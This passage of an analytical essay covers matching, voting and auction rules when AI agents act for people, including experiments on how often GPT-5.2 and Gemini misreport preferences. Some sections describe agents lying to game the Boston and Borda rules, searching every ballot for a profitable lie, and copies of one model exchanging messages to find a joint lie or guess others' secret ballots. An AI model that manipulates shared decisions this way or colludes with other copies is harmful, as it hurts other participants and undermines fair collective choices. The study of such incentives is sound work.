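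Both rules leave Cy and P as a blocking pair, since Cy prefers P to R and P prefers Cy to Bo. A school district can refuse to admit Cy to P, but in a job market Cy's agent could write to P right away. Instability may therefore be a bigger problem once agents can send such messages with almost no effort.

The Boston rule, named after the city's former school-assignment system, works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Ann gets Q and Cy gets P in the first round. Q is already taken when Bo asks for it, so he has to take R. He would have gotten Q if he had listed it first.

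The table compares honest reports with what happens when Bo puts Q above P and the others stay honest.

| Rule | Everyone honest | Bo lists Q first |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Ann P, Bo Q, Cy R | Ann P, Bo Q, Cy R |
| Adjusted rule | Ann Q, Bo P, Cy R | Ann P, Bo Q, Cy R |
| Top trading cycles | Ann Q, Bo P, Cy R | Ann P, Bo Q, Cy R |
| Boston | Ann Q, Bo R, Cy P | Ann R, Bo Q, Cy P |

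Bo's lie does not change the matching under deferred acceptance. Under the adjusted rule and top trading cycles, it makes both him and Ann lose their first choices. Under the Boston rule, he gains and Ann drops to her last choice. If she had anticipated the lie, she could have listed P first, which would have produced the deferred acceptance matching.

Under the Boston rule, families who don't rank schools strategically lose out to those who do. *Trade-offs in School Choice* (2014) reports that lawmakers in England banned very similar rules in 2007 because they seemed to give sophisticated applicants an unfair advantage. If AI agents applied on families' behalf, that advantage would go to the families with the better models.

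Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are strategy-proof for applicants, but the adjusted rule and Boston are not. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that is strategy-proof for the proposing side. Deferred acceptance sometimes leaves swaps like Ann and Bo's undone, so no rule can be stable and also strategy-proof and efficient for applicants in every market.

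### Twenty-one thousand small markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested these four rules and random serial dictatorship on language models. Each market had five job seekers and five employers with one vacancy each. The researchers wrote five sets of preferences and presented each as a job market, as high-school admissions and as nursery places, changing only the names. They also tested two versions of free negotiation between agents. They ran each of these seven arrangements 100 times for each of 30 combinations of preferences, framing and model.

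The models were GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each job seeker's agent saw its own true ranking, everyone else's preferences and a step-by-step description of the rule. The description left out the rule's name and whether honesty was the best strategy. The agent's goal was to match with a company as high as possible on its true list. It then submitted a ranking, which counted as honest only if identical to the true one.

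Hoshino and colleagues gave agents full information because that makes it easiest to lie successfully. Real applicants rarely know how their rivals will rank every employer.

The experiment also gave the agents their rankings, so it did not test whether they could work out what a person wants. An agent that copied the ranking it was given would have scored 100 percent for honesty.

### Negotiation without a central rule

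In the negotiated markets, employers also had agents. Talks lasted up to 30 rounds, with one message each way per round. In one version, the platform paired every job seeker with a random employer each round. In the other, job seekers chose whom to approach. When an employer accepted an application, the match was final.

In every setting, random pairing produced stable matchings in at most 60 percent of trials and matchings that were efficient for job seekers in at most 46 percent. Deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting, and random serial dictatorship produced efficient ones in at least 99 percent.

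Agents did much better when they could choose whom to talk to. In three of the 30 settings, this kind of negotiation produced stable matchings in 99 or 100 percent of trials, about as often as deferred acceptance did. Deferred acceptance was significantly better in the other 27.

The comparison favours the central rules somewhat. They used the employers' true rankings directly, so half the participants could not make a mistake, whereas in negotiation the employers' agents had to make their own decisions. The negotiating agents also had instructions to "consider compromising" when a partner was low on their list. With random pairing, two agents who stayed unmatched for all 30 rounds would meet about six times, so an agent could often safely wait for a better partner. An agent that settled early would have made the same mistake as Microsoft's shopping agents, which accepted the first proposal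 they received, and here the instructions may have encouraged it.

### How often agents were honest

Three of the five sets of preferences came from Cerrone and colleagues, who had tested people on deferred acceptance and the adjusted rule, so agents and people can be compared fairly directly on those two rules. In two of these three markets, at least one job seeker can gain by lying under the adjusted rule. The first two rows of the table below cover these two markets. For the other rules, the human figures come from experiments with different markets and instructions, including a 2006 study by Chen and Sönmez whose results *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) summarises.

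| Rule | Can lying pay? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | 55% |
| Adjusted rule | Sometimes | 87% | 64% and 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40% and 60% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Typically 70–90% with Gemini | 50% in one test |
| Boston | Often | Lowest of the five | Under 14% in one test |

Some of the lies told under deferred acceptance, like Bo's, also seem to have made no difference. If each of five agents is honest with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all five are honest in only 77 percent of markets (0.95⁵). Yet deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting.

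The agents often lied under the **Boston** rule, and many of the liars got a better match than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the preferences published for one market, honest reports give agent E its last choice. E can get its fourth choice by listing it first, but agent C then falls from its first choice to its last. In another market, agent D can move from its last choice to its second by lying, and E drops only one place. The harm to others can thus be much larger or much smaller than the liar's gain.

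Under **the adjusted rule**, lies helped the liar much less often, and many left the liar worse off. One of the two manipulable markets shows why a helpful lie is hard to find. Lea, the agent who can gain, ranks five firms V, W, X, Y, Z and gets X, her third choice, if everyone is honest. If she moves Y above X, V and W still reject her, so she applies next to Y, which ranks her first and drops Max, whom it had been holding. Max had kept three other applicants out of Y, so the rule deletes Y from his list and starts again. Y now takes Noa, who would otherwise have pushed Lea out of V. Lea gets V, her first choice, and Max drops from his first choice to his second.

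Under plain deferred acceptance, the same lie would have left Lea with Y, her fourth choice. To profit from the lie here, she has to foresee that the rule will start over without Max and so cancel her application to Y. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents whose lies backfired had misunderstood the procedure or tried to be too clever.

**Top trading cycles** is strategy-proof, yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini were less honest under it than under deferred acceptance in nearly every setting. GPT-5.2 was usually more honest under it than under the adjusted rule, while Gemini was usually less honest. In the job framing, top trading cycles produced efficient matchings in fewer than half the trials in some settings for three of the five sets of preferences, although honest reports would have made every matching efficient.

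In three of the five markets, deferred acceptance, the adjusted rule and top trading cycles would all have produced efficient outcomes if agents had reported honestly. In two of those three, the rules designed for efficiency did worse than deferred acceptance because more agents lied and, as with Bo, the lies prevented good trades. In the two markets where deferred acceptance is inefficient even with honest reports, the other two rules improved efficiency as intended. A platform choosing among the three rules would need some idea of how often its applicants would want to swap.

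**The job framing.** Agents lied more when Hoshino and colleagues described the market as one for jobs than when they described it as one for schools or nurseries, and GPT-5.2 accounted for most of the difference. Average honesty was 58 percent for jobs and 62 percent for the other two. Given the figures in the table, those averages are too low to cover only the five rules, but they would fit if the calculation counted the negotiated markets, where nobody submits a ranking, as zero. In that case, the gap for the five rules alone is about five points. The mathematics was the same in all three settings, so a platform cannot assume that a model that is honest in school admissions will be equally honest in hiring.

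### Are agents more responsive to strategy-proofness than people?

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that strategy-proof mechanisms work even better on agents than on humans. Their best evidence is the comparison between the first two rows of the table. Theory predicts more honesty under deferred acceptance than under the adjusted rule, because only the adjusted rule ever rewards lying. Agents behaved as predicted, but people were more honest under the adjusted rule.

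But agents were more honest than people under both rules, so strategy-proofness cannot explain the whole difference. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the opposite prediction for the adjusted rule. They expected agents to exploit it and be less honest than people.

How often the agents lied also does not match their chance of gaining from it. In three of the five markets, nobody could profit from lying under the adjusted rule. The agents knew all the preferences and could in principle have worked this out, but with one exception they were still significantly less honest than under deferred acceptance. They seem to have reacted more to the description of the rule than to the market they were in.

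Another problem with the descriptions is that, in the paper's appendix, the prompt for deferred acceptance also contains the second part of the adjusted rule, which deletes firms from applicants' lists. If the agents received that text, they had the same instructions under both rules. That is unlikely, because identical instructions should not have produced such consistent differences. A mistake in preparing the appendix is a simpler explanation, but the researchers should confirm which text they used, because the comparison between the two rules depends on it.

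#### The people in the comparison

Cerrone and colleagues tested three versions of the adjusted rule. In the two manipulable markets, people could choose whether to let the rule delete a school from their list, while the agents got a version that deleted it automatically. In the one market where people tried both versions, 71 percent were honest when they could choose and 62 percent when deletion was automatic. So the gap between agents and people under the adjusted rule might have been wider if both had faced the same version.

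People also played 20 rounds, while each agent submitted a single list. People's honesty started high and fell over the first few rounds. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may naturally start by telling the truth and later try something else to see what happens. An agent that plays only once has no later rounds in which to experiment.

People's honesty varies too much between experiments for any single figure to be a good benchmark. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that honesty rates under deferred acceptance in earlier experiments ranged from 16 percent to above 90 percent. In the paper's own experiment, 324 parents and 216 students ranked seven schools, competing for places in groups of 18. Only 26 percent of the parents were honest under deferred acceptance and 29 percent under the adjusted rule, a difference that could easily be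 due to chance. Most participants had understood the instructions, since 88 percent passed a comprehension quiz.

In that experiment, no lie told under deferred acceptance improved the person's own assignment, and most left it unchanged. Significantly more lies affected the outcome under the adjusted rule. Deferred acceptance can therefore protect users whose agents misreport for no good reason, whether or not it leads the agents to report honestly.

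Freer and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test lied more under every rule. Under the adjusted rule, they tended to get worse schools, though the evidence for this was weaker. A more capable model might likewise try harder to gain by lying, and might or might not succeed.

#### Famous rules

Some agents may have recalled the answer from their training data. The prompts named no rules, but these agents named them in their written reasoning and mentioned that telling the truth was the dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other participants do. Deferred acceptance appears in many textbooks and lecture notes, usually with the remark that honesty is the best strategy.

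Recall would help explain the weak result for top trading cycles. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) analyses how a participant could see that honesty is best. If swapping two neighbouring entries in a list can only change which of those two the participant gets, the participant should obviously put the preferred one first. Repeating this for every pair of neighbours leads to the honest list. The rules of serial dictatorship make it plain that a swap has no other effect. The same is true under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, but it follows from a theorem and is hard to see from the rules.

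That fits the near-perfect honesty under random serial dictatorship. It doesn't explain why the agents were so much more honest under deferred acceptance than under top trading cycles, since it is hard to see under either rule that honesty is the best strategy. Familiarity could explain the difference. Hoshino and colleagues also took their wording for deferred acceptance from the instructions in a published experiment with people, but wrote their own for top trading cycles.

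An agent trained on textbooks that explain these rules is more like a person who has been given advice. In *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, Hermstrüwer (2019) found that telling people their best strategy under deferred acceptance made them more likely to report their preferences truthfully and made the resulting matches more stable. Similar information did not make people more likely to play their best strategy under the Boston rule, where that strategy is harder to carry out. Some of the agents' lead over people under deferred acceptance may therefore come from comparing informed agents with uninformed people.

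Whether an agent worked out the right answer or remembered it matters to a platform that writes its own rule, though it may not matter to a user. The agent can't have learned the answer for a new rule from a textbook, and a small change to a familiar strategy-proof rule can make lying worthwhile. For example, if a school system uses deferred acceptance but lets pupils list only three schools, a pupil may do better by replacing a popular school with a safe one. An agent that recognises the rule but overlooks the limit could leave its user without a place.

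#### Missing tests

No published study seems to have tested agents on disguised matching rules. A good model would probably recognise deferred acceptance even if a researcher described it as a way of assigning moorings to boats. A better test would have the platform reverse every submitted list before running the rule, so that an agent's best strategy is to submit its true ranking in reverse. An agent that only copies its list, or only remembers that honesty is best, would get this wrong. In a related study of people, Guillen and Veszteg (2019) examined whether participants in matching experiments tell the truth because it is a focal point, the answer that naturally stands out.

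How agents behave when information is private is also untested. Lea can work out which lie helps her only if she knows the other agents' lists and how the firms rank everyone. Without that knowledge, lying could leave her with Y, so agents in a realistic market might be more honest under the adjusted rule. However, most of the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment lied even though they had only partial information.

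The most urgent need is for tests with reasoning models, because these models could affect some rules much more than others. With five firms there are only 120 complete rankings. An agent that knows everyone's preferences and can run code could try all 120 in a fraction of a second and submit the one that gives its user the best match. It would find Lea's lie every time under the adjusted rule, but under deferred acceptance it would find that no ranking gives its user a better match than the truthful one.

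Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may be honest under the adjusted rule because it is too complicated to game. Such agents would remove that protection, at least where they can obtain or guess the other lists. In 2019, the Flemish education ministry took the first steps towards using the adjusted rule for school places. If families asked AI agents to fill in their forms, that would be a harder test of the rule than any experiment so far.

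Agents may still struggle to compute stable matchings without code. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested seven models on this task, using written rankings. Reasoning models generally did best on easy and medium problems, but all seven had trouble with the hard ones. The models date from the first half of 2025, and the finding is mainly a reason to have ordinary software run the matching rule.

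### When employers' agents report too

In Hoshino and colleagues' central markets, only the job seekers' side could lie. This matters because Alvin Roth showed in 1982 that no mechanism can always produce a stable matching and be strategy-proof for both sides.

The market with Tom, Ines and two landlords proves this, because someone in it can gain by lying under any stable rule. A stable rule has to choose either the matching both tenants like best or the one both landlords like best. If it chooses the tenants' favourite, the park landlord can get Ines by claiming that she would never let to Tom. If it chooses the landlords' favourite, Tom can claim that he would accept only the flat by the park, which makes the tenants' favourite the only stable matching.

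Under deferred acceptance, only the side that receives applications has an incentive to misreport its preferences. In a job market, that side is the employers, who are likely to have better agents and more information about previous years. An employer's agent could sometimes gain by rejecting applicants it would be happy to hire. Researchers could measure how often this happens by repeating the experiment with agents on both sides submitting rankings.

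Employers can gain this way only in markets with more than one stable matching. The market with Ann, Bo and Cy has just one, and in it P and Q already have their first choices.

### Matching without submitting rankings

Many people would not let a central rule choose their match. In *From Preference to Reciprocity*, Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026) simulated a marriage market in China with 50 men and 50 women, using language models to judge how much each person would like the others. The agents represented invented people and never submitted rankings. Each agent met a few candidates at a time, scored them and could propose to anyone it preferred to its current partner. The recipient accepted if it preferred the proposer to its own current partner.

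An agent therefore had to weigh how much it liked someone against the chance of rejection. If a candidate j would improve on i's present situation by ΔU, and i estimates the probability of acceptance as p, the agent proposes to whoever has the highest value of

ΔU × p.

Each agent started without knowing the probabilities and learned them from its own rejections and acceptances. The formula included a bonus for uncertainty, so that agents would sometimes try candidates they knew little about.

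Over 50 runs, this method averaged a welfare score of 56.01, about 2 percent higher than the 54.87 for deferred acceptance, which used everyone's complete rankings. Learning who was likely to accept contributed little to this gain, since agents that ignored the odds and proposed to the person they liked best scored 55.92. Even agents that proposed to a random person they preferred to their current partner scored 55.24.

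A stable matching need not have the highest welfare, so a method with less information can do better than one that guarantees stability. Suppose Ada and Xan would value each other at 6, Ada and Yan at 5, Bea and Xan at 5, and Bea and Yan at 1. Pairing Ada with Yan and Bea with Xan gives a total of 20 across the four people. But Ada and Xan would both rather have each other, so the only stable matching pairs them and leaves Bea with Yan, for a total of 14.

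Deferred acceptance left no blocking pairs in the simulation, but the agents' method left some. How much that matters depends on whether people could still find each other afterwards. Fan and colleagues measured welfare using the models' own scores, so the result does not show how happy real couples would be. It also provides no evidence about honesty, because the software made every agent accept or refuse according to its scores.

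The simulation suggests a way to improve Hoshino and colleagues' negotiated markets, where the first accepted application was final. Fan and colleagues let most new couples part if someone better came along, and made pairs permanent only gradually. Deferred acceptance relies on the same freedom to change one's mind, which let Q hold Ann's application and still take Bo when he applied. Negotiating agents might reach stable matchings far more often if employers could hold an application for a few rounds before committing.

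## Voting rules and the agents that could manipulate them

A matching rule gives each participant a partner, but sometimes a group of users must choose one option for everybody, such as a supplier or a meeting time. Each user's agent can then submit a ballot, and a voting rule picks the winner. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to represent individuals in groups looking for a consensus. They define a good representative as one that leads to the outcome the group would have reached if the person had taken part. By that definition, an agent for somebody who votes tactically should vote tactically too.

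The group could also ask a single model to choose for everyone. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three models in that role and found that some models' choices followed a rule for combining preferences more consistently than others'. Users who want to know in advance how their wishes will count need to agree on a rule first.

### A profitable lie in a Borda count

A bakery, a café and a florist want to hire one courier between them, and four couriers, A, B, C and D, have made offers. The bakery and the café both rank them A, B, C, D. The florist ranks them B, C, D, A. The three firms use a Borda count, which gives a courier 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6, C with 4 and D with 1.

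Suppose the café's agent reports A, C, D, B instead. A still has 6 points, but B falls to 5 and C rises to 5, so A wins. The café and the bakery get their favourite courier, while the florist drops from its first choice to its last. The agent couldn't give A more points, because A was already at the top of its ballot, so it took points from A's closest rival, B, by ranking it last.

B may not have deserved to win. Two of the three firms prefer A to every other courier, so a count of first choices would have elected A. Borda elects B because the florist ranks A last and nobody ranks B below second. Even if every agent is honest, the firms still have to decide how much one firm's strong objection should count.

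The weakness may also affect public rankings of AI models. Many of these rely on people comparing two anonymous answers, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that such rankings implicitly follow the Borda rule. A supporter of one model who can tell which model wrote which answer could vote for a mediocre third model whenever it is compared with the favourite's closest rival.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

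A different rule could remove the benefit of this particular lie, but hardly any rule makes every lie useless. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when there are at least three options, any voting rule that is deterministic, onto and non-dictatorial is manipulable, as *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. A rule is deterministic if the same ballots always produce the same single winner, onto if every option wins for some set of ballots, and non-dictatorial if no voter's favourite is guaranteed to win whatever the others report. The theorem also assumes that voters may rank the options in any order.

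Write P for everyone's true rankings, P₋ᵢ for the rankings of everyone except voter i, and f for the rule. Under any rule that meets the conditions, there is some P, some voter i and some false ballot b such that

voter i prefers f(b, P₋ᵢ) to f(P).

Most ways of avoiding the conditions are unattractive. The three firms could agree to consider only A and B and take a majority vote, which gives nobody a reason to lie but ignores two couriers. They could let the bakery decide. Or they could draw one ballot at random and hire the courier at the top of it. No firm could then gain by lying, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice is hired. But a courier that the other two firms dislike could win.

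### Options on a line

There is a much better way to avoid manipulation when the options have a natural order and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each user has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences over meeting times are often single-peaked.

Suppose five users would most like to meet at 9, 10, 11, 14 and 16 o'clock. The median rule picks the middle report, which is 11. The users who want 14 and 16 can only make the meeting earlier by misreporting, and those who want 9 and 10 can only make it later. The remaining user already has her favourite time. *Mechanism Design for Congested Facility Location* (2024) uses this argument to prove that the rule is strategy-proof when a group chooses where to put a shared facility. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because single-peaked preferences exclude many possible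 rankings.

Taking the average would let a user gain by lying. Honest reports would average to 12:00, but the user who wants 16:00 could claim to want 21:00 and shift the meeting to 13:00. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the same problem with people who rate AI outputs. In its example, an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by exaggerating, but the median stays at 6.

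Under the median rule, a group of users can't all gain by lying either. To make the meeting earlier than 11, at least one user who wants 11 or later would have to report an earlier time, and that user would be worse off. Some mistakes about what a user wants also don't change the meeting time. If an agent thinks its user wants 18 when she wants 16, the meeting stays at 11, but if it thinks she wants 10, the meeting moves to 10.

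A strategy-proof rule can still give a poor outcome. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) also lists a rule that always picks the leftmost report. In this example, the rule picks 9 o'clock. Nobody can get a better time by lying, but the five users' favourite times are a total of 15 hours away from it. The median gives the smallest possible total, 11 hours.

This protection against manipulation fails when preferences have two peaks. Suppose the user who wants to meet at 16:00 could also manage early morning but has to be elsewhere around midday. She might prefer 10:00 to 11:00, and by claiming to want 9:00 she would move the meeting from 11:00 to 10:00.

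Choosing a courier is harder still, because couriers differ in price, speed and reliability. A group can take the median of each separately, and *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) notes that this is still strategy-proof when users want the outcome as close as possible to their ideal. But there may be no courier with the median price, speed and reliability.

### Whether a useful lie is hard to find

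The theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists in some election, but *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) stresses that the theorem does not show how hard the lie is to find. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick argued that manipulation is a real threat only if a useful lie is easy to compute. Researchers have since shown that finding one is NP-hard under some rules, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows.

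This offers little protection in the elections that delegated agents are likely to hold. With five options, as in the matching markets with five firms, an agent that knows the other reports can try all 120 rankings. A program that checks a million rankings a second would need about four seconds for ten options and 15 days for fifteen, but few committees vote on fifteen suppliers without making a shortlist first.

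Under some rules, an agent doesn't need to search for the right ballot. To elect A under Borda, the café's agent can put A first and then list the other couriers by their points from the other two ballots, lowest first. The resulting ballot, A, D, C, B, will elect A if any ballot can.

NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and an agent just needs a method that works in the election it is in. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* argues that strategic voting is a more serious problem with software agents because they may have so much computing power. It also warns that strategic voting favours voters who know how others intend to vote. The café's agent needed to know the other ballots to tell that its lie would work, and a platform can keep those ballots secret.

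### Which rules are easier to learn to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much that secrecy helps. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, far simpler than language models, to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network's input was how much its own voter valued each candidate, plus one other piece of information, such as who would win if everyone voted honestly or which candidate would win each head-to-head vote. The other voters always voted honestly.

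The researchers measured the profit from a ballot as

(value of the new winner − value of the honest winner) / (value of the best candidate − value of the worst).

Borda was one of the easiest of the eight rules to manipulate, and even fairly small neural networks could learn to do it. Its inventor reportedly said it was "intended for only honest men". Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was much more resistant, although a voter with full information could have gained quite a lot by manipulating it.

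The rules most resistant to manipulation overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which both compare candidates head to head. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the courier election, A beats every rival by two votes to one, so Minimax would pick A if everyone voted honestly. The bakery and the café would have no reason to lie, and the florist couldn't change the result by lying, since it already ranks A last. The drawback is that the florist's strong objection to A no longer counts.

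Networks that knew only who would win an honest vote made 30 to 40 percent of the maximum profit against instant runoff, but almost nothing against Minimax and Split Cycle. A platform that uses instant runoff should therefore avoid publishing provisional results. Networks that knew the head-to-head winners learned to profit under all eight rules in two of the three kinds of election that Holliday and colleagues simulated. In the third kind, where voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not profit against the Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson rules.

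Manipulation is NP-hard under Nanson's rule, yet networks learned to profit from lying under it in the other two kinds of election. Complexity still had some effect, as networks captured a smaller share of the possible profit when the number of candidates rose from three to six. But the networks' failures don't show that a language model able to write and run its own code would fail too.

AI can also help to design voting rules. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains networks to find rules that produce high welfare and withstand strategic voting. But training cannot get around the theorem, and a rule that passes many tests may still have a flaw. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025), a language model wrote a rule for choosing two places on a line. The rule split voters into a left and a right group and chose the weighted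 median of each. It was strategy-proof for the five voters it was designed for. With six voters, three of them with extra weight, one of these at the edge of the left group could gain by pretending to belong to the right group, where the extra weight pulled the second place closer.

### A benchmark that has no model results yet

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would test language models under the easiest conditions for lying. A model receives its own true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. After the model votes, a program checks every ballot the model could have submitted to determine whether any lie would have helped and what the best one would have achieved.

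There are 600 elections, each with three, four or five options. In exactly half of them, a voter could get a better result by misreporting its preferences. The five voting rules are Borda, instant runoff, plurality (the most first choices wins), approval (voters approve as many options as they like) and Copeland (the most head-to-head victories wins). Each model would vote under four framings. In the first, it is told to follow its true preferences. In the second, it is told to get the best winner it can. In the third, it is told that honest voting is important for collective decisions. In the fourth, it is told that it is an expert on voting and asked for the best ballot.

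When the model could gain by lying, the benchmark records how often it finds a lie that helps, how often it gets the best possible result, and how often it lies without gaining anything. When no lie would help, the benchmark records how often the model lies anyway. A count of lies alone could include arithmetic errors as well as deliberate manipulation.

**The published paper reports no language model results on the test.** It gives only baselines for interpreting future scores and a plan to collect 9,600 responses from four models. A voter who submits random ballots finds a useful lie in 22 percent of the elections that have one, and submits something other than the honest ballot in 93 percent of the elections where lying cannot help. Perfect search finds a useful lie whenever one exists, and the resulting winner is on average 1.26 places higher in the voter's true ranking.

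Random ballots succeed more often under instant runoff (30 percent) than under Borda (13 percent). These rates don't necessarily contradict the results from trained networks, because they show only what share of the possible ballots would work. Few ballots work under Borda, but a simple method finds one. The benchmark also contains the same number of manipulable elections for each rule, so the rates don't reflect how rare such elections are in practice.

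The benchmark has no results yet, but two of its design choices could distort future ones. First, it counts any departure from the true ranking as a lie, even under plurality, where swapping one's third and fourth choices can't affect the outcome. Second, the models have to answer with only a ballot, within 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a count. A real agent might have much more time and could run the same exhaustive search as the benchmark's program.

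### How language models have voted so far

No published study seems to have measured how often language models vote strategically or how often they gain by it. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Korecki and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with human voters and found that the models' choices were more uniform. The voting method and the order of the options also affected how the models voted. But the experiment measured how closely the models' votes resembled people's, not whether the models misreported their preferences.

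In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery, proposed laws and voted on them. Software enforced the laws that passed, which could penalize large catches or remove an agent. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish for all five, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, some of which removed members, but voted them down. Those votes may have been sincere, since an agent can honestly oppose a law that expels somebody.

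In experiments on other mechanisms, the agents tested by Hoshino and colleagues gained by misreporting under the simple Boston rule but often hurt themselves under the complicated adjusted rule. Ranking a rival last on a Borda ballot is a fairly simple lie, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could probably find it too.

Models may also misreport when honesty is their best strategy, as older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku did in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026). Prompts to think about opponents made these models play worse overall, but explaining why honesty was safe cut the average error in their matching rankings from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent. A platform that uses the median rule could easily add a similar explanation to its instructions.

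People often miss chances to gain from their votes. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) examined 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader. In about 70 percent of them, at least one member could have voted differently and got a better result by their own stated preferences. An agent that checks every ballot it could cast would miss far fewer of these chances, so a rule that has worked well for a human committee may not keep working once agents fill in the ballots.

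### Many voters running on one model

If the bakery, the café and the florist all use agents built on the same model, those agents may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

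*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among people, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

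Mixing models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open models on whether claims were true, mostly inferring their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. The paper also cites an estimate that a panel of nine frontier models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

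These figures come from questions with right answers, whereas each agent in an election reports the wishes of a different user. Shared bias is still a danger. If a model tends to overestimate how much its users care about price, every ballot will shift towards the cheapest courier. The median rule can tolerate one agent's mistake, but if every agent reports a time that is an hour too late, the meeting will be an hour too late.

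Letting the agents talk before they vote would not necessarily help either. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent deciding on a user's behalf was more likely to choose wrongly when other agents gave it misleading advice, and larger groups swayed it more.

Several agents can also misreport their preferences in the same way at the same time. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games and found that they varied little in how deeply they reasoned about strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The study didn't measure voting, but it suggests that different models might spot similar opportunities to manipulate a vote and differ in whether they take them. Copies of one model with the same instructions would probably do the same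 thing.

In the courier election, that could backfire. If the bakery's agent and the café's agent both report A, C, D, B, then A and C tie on 6 points. If the tie-break favours C, both firms get their third choice instead of the second choice they would have got with honest ballots. Reporting A, D, C, B is safer, because A wins whether one or both of them submit it. But if the florist's agent anticipates this, it can report D, B, C, A. D then wins by 7 points to 6, although all three firms would have preferred B.

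Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when every voter strategises. The benchmark controls only one voter in its main design, though an appendix extends the exact search to coalitions. With five options, each agent can cast 120 different ballots, so two agents have 14,400 pairs to check. Copies of one model that could exchange messages could therefore easily find the best joint lie.

Agents that share a model might be able to guess each other's secret ballots. The café's agent could work out how it would vote for a florist and assume the florist's agent voted the same way. If such guesses are good, hiding the ballots would protect instant runoff much less than the experiments with neural networks suggest. Researchers could test this by asking a model to predict ballots that copies of it had cast for other users, then checking whether the predictions were accurate enough for an agent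 to gain by misreporting its user's preferences.

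## Auctions that assign tasks and pay agents for truthful bids

When the café's agent ranked a courier last to help its own favourite win, the florist was worse off and the café paid nothing. An auction can remove the reason to lie by charging bidders for the harm their bids do to others. Deferred acceptance removes it without payments, but only for the side that applies. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out such auctions, because it assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas every bidder prefers paying less to paying more.

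### Paying for what others lose

The best-known rule of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each bidder reports how much it values every item, and the platform picks the assignment with the highest total reported value. The platform then charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without that bidder minus the total value they get with it.

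Suppose two agents each need one of two delivery slots. Agent 1 values slot a at 10 and slot b at 6. Agent 2 values them at 8 and 7. The platform gives slot a to agent 1 and slot b to agent 2, because that assignment is worth 17 in total and the reverse is worth 14. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have had slot a, worth 8, instead of slot b, worth 7, so agent 1 pays the difference of 1. Agent 2 pays nothing, because agent 1 would have had slot a anyway.

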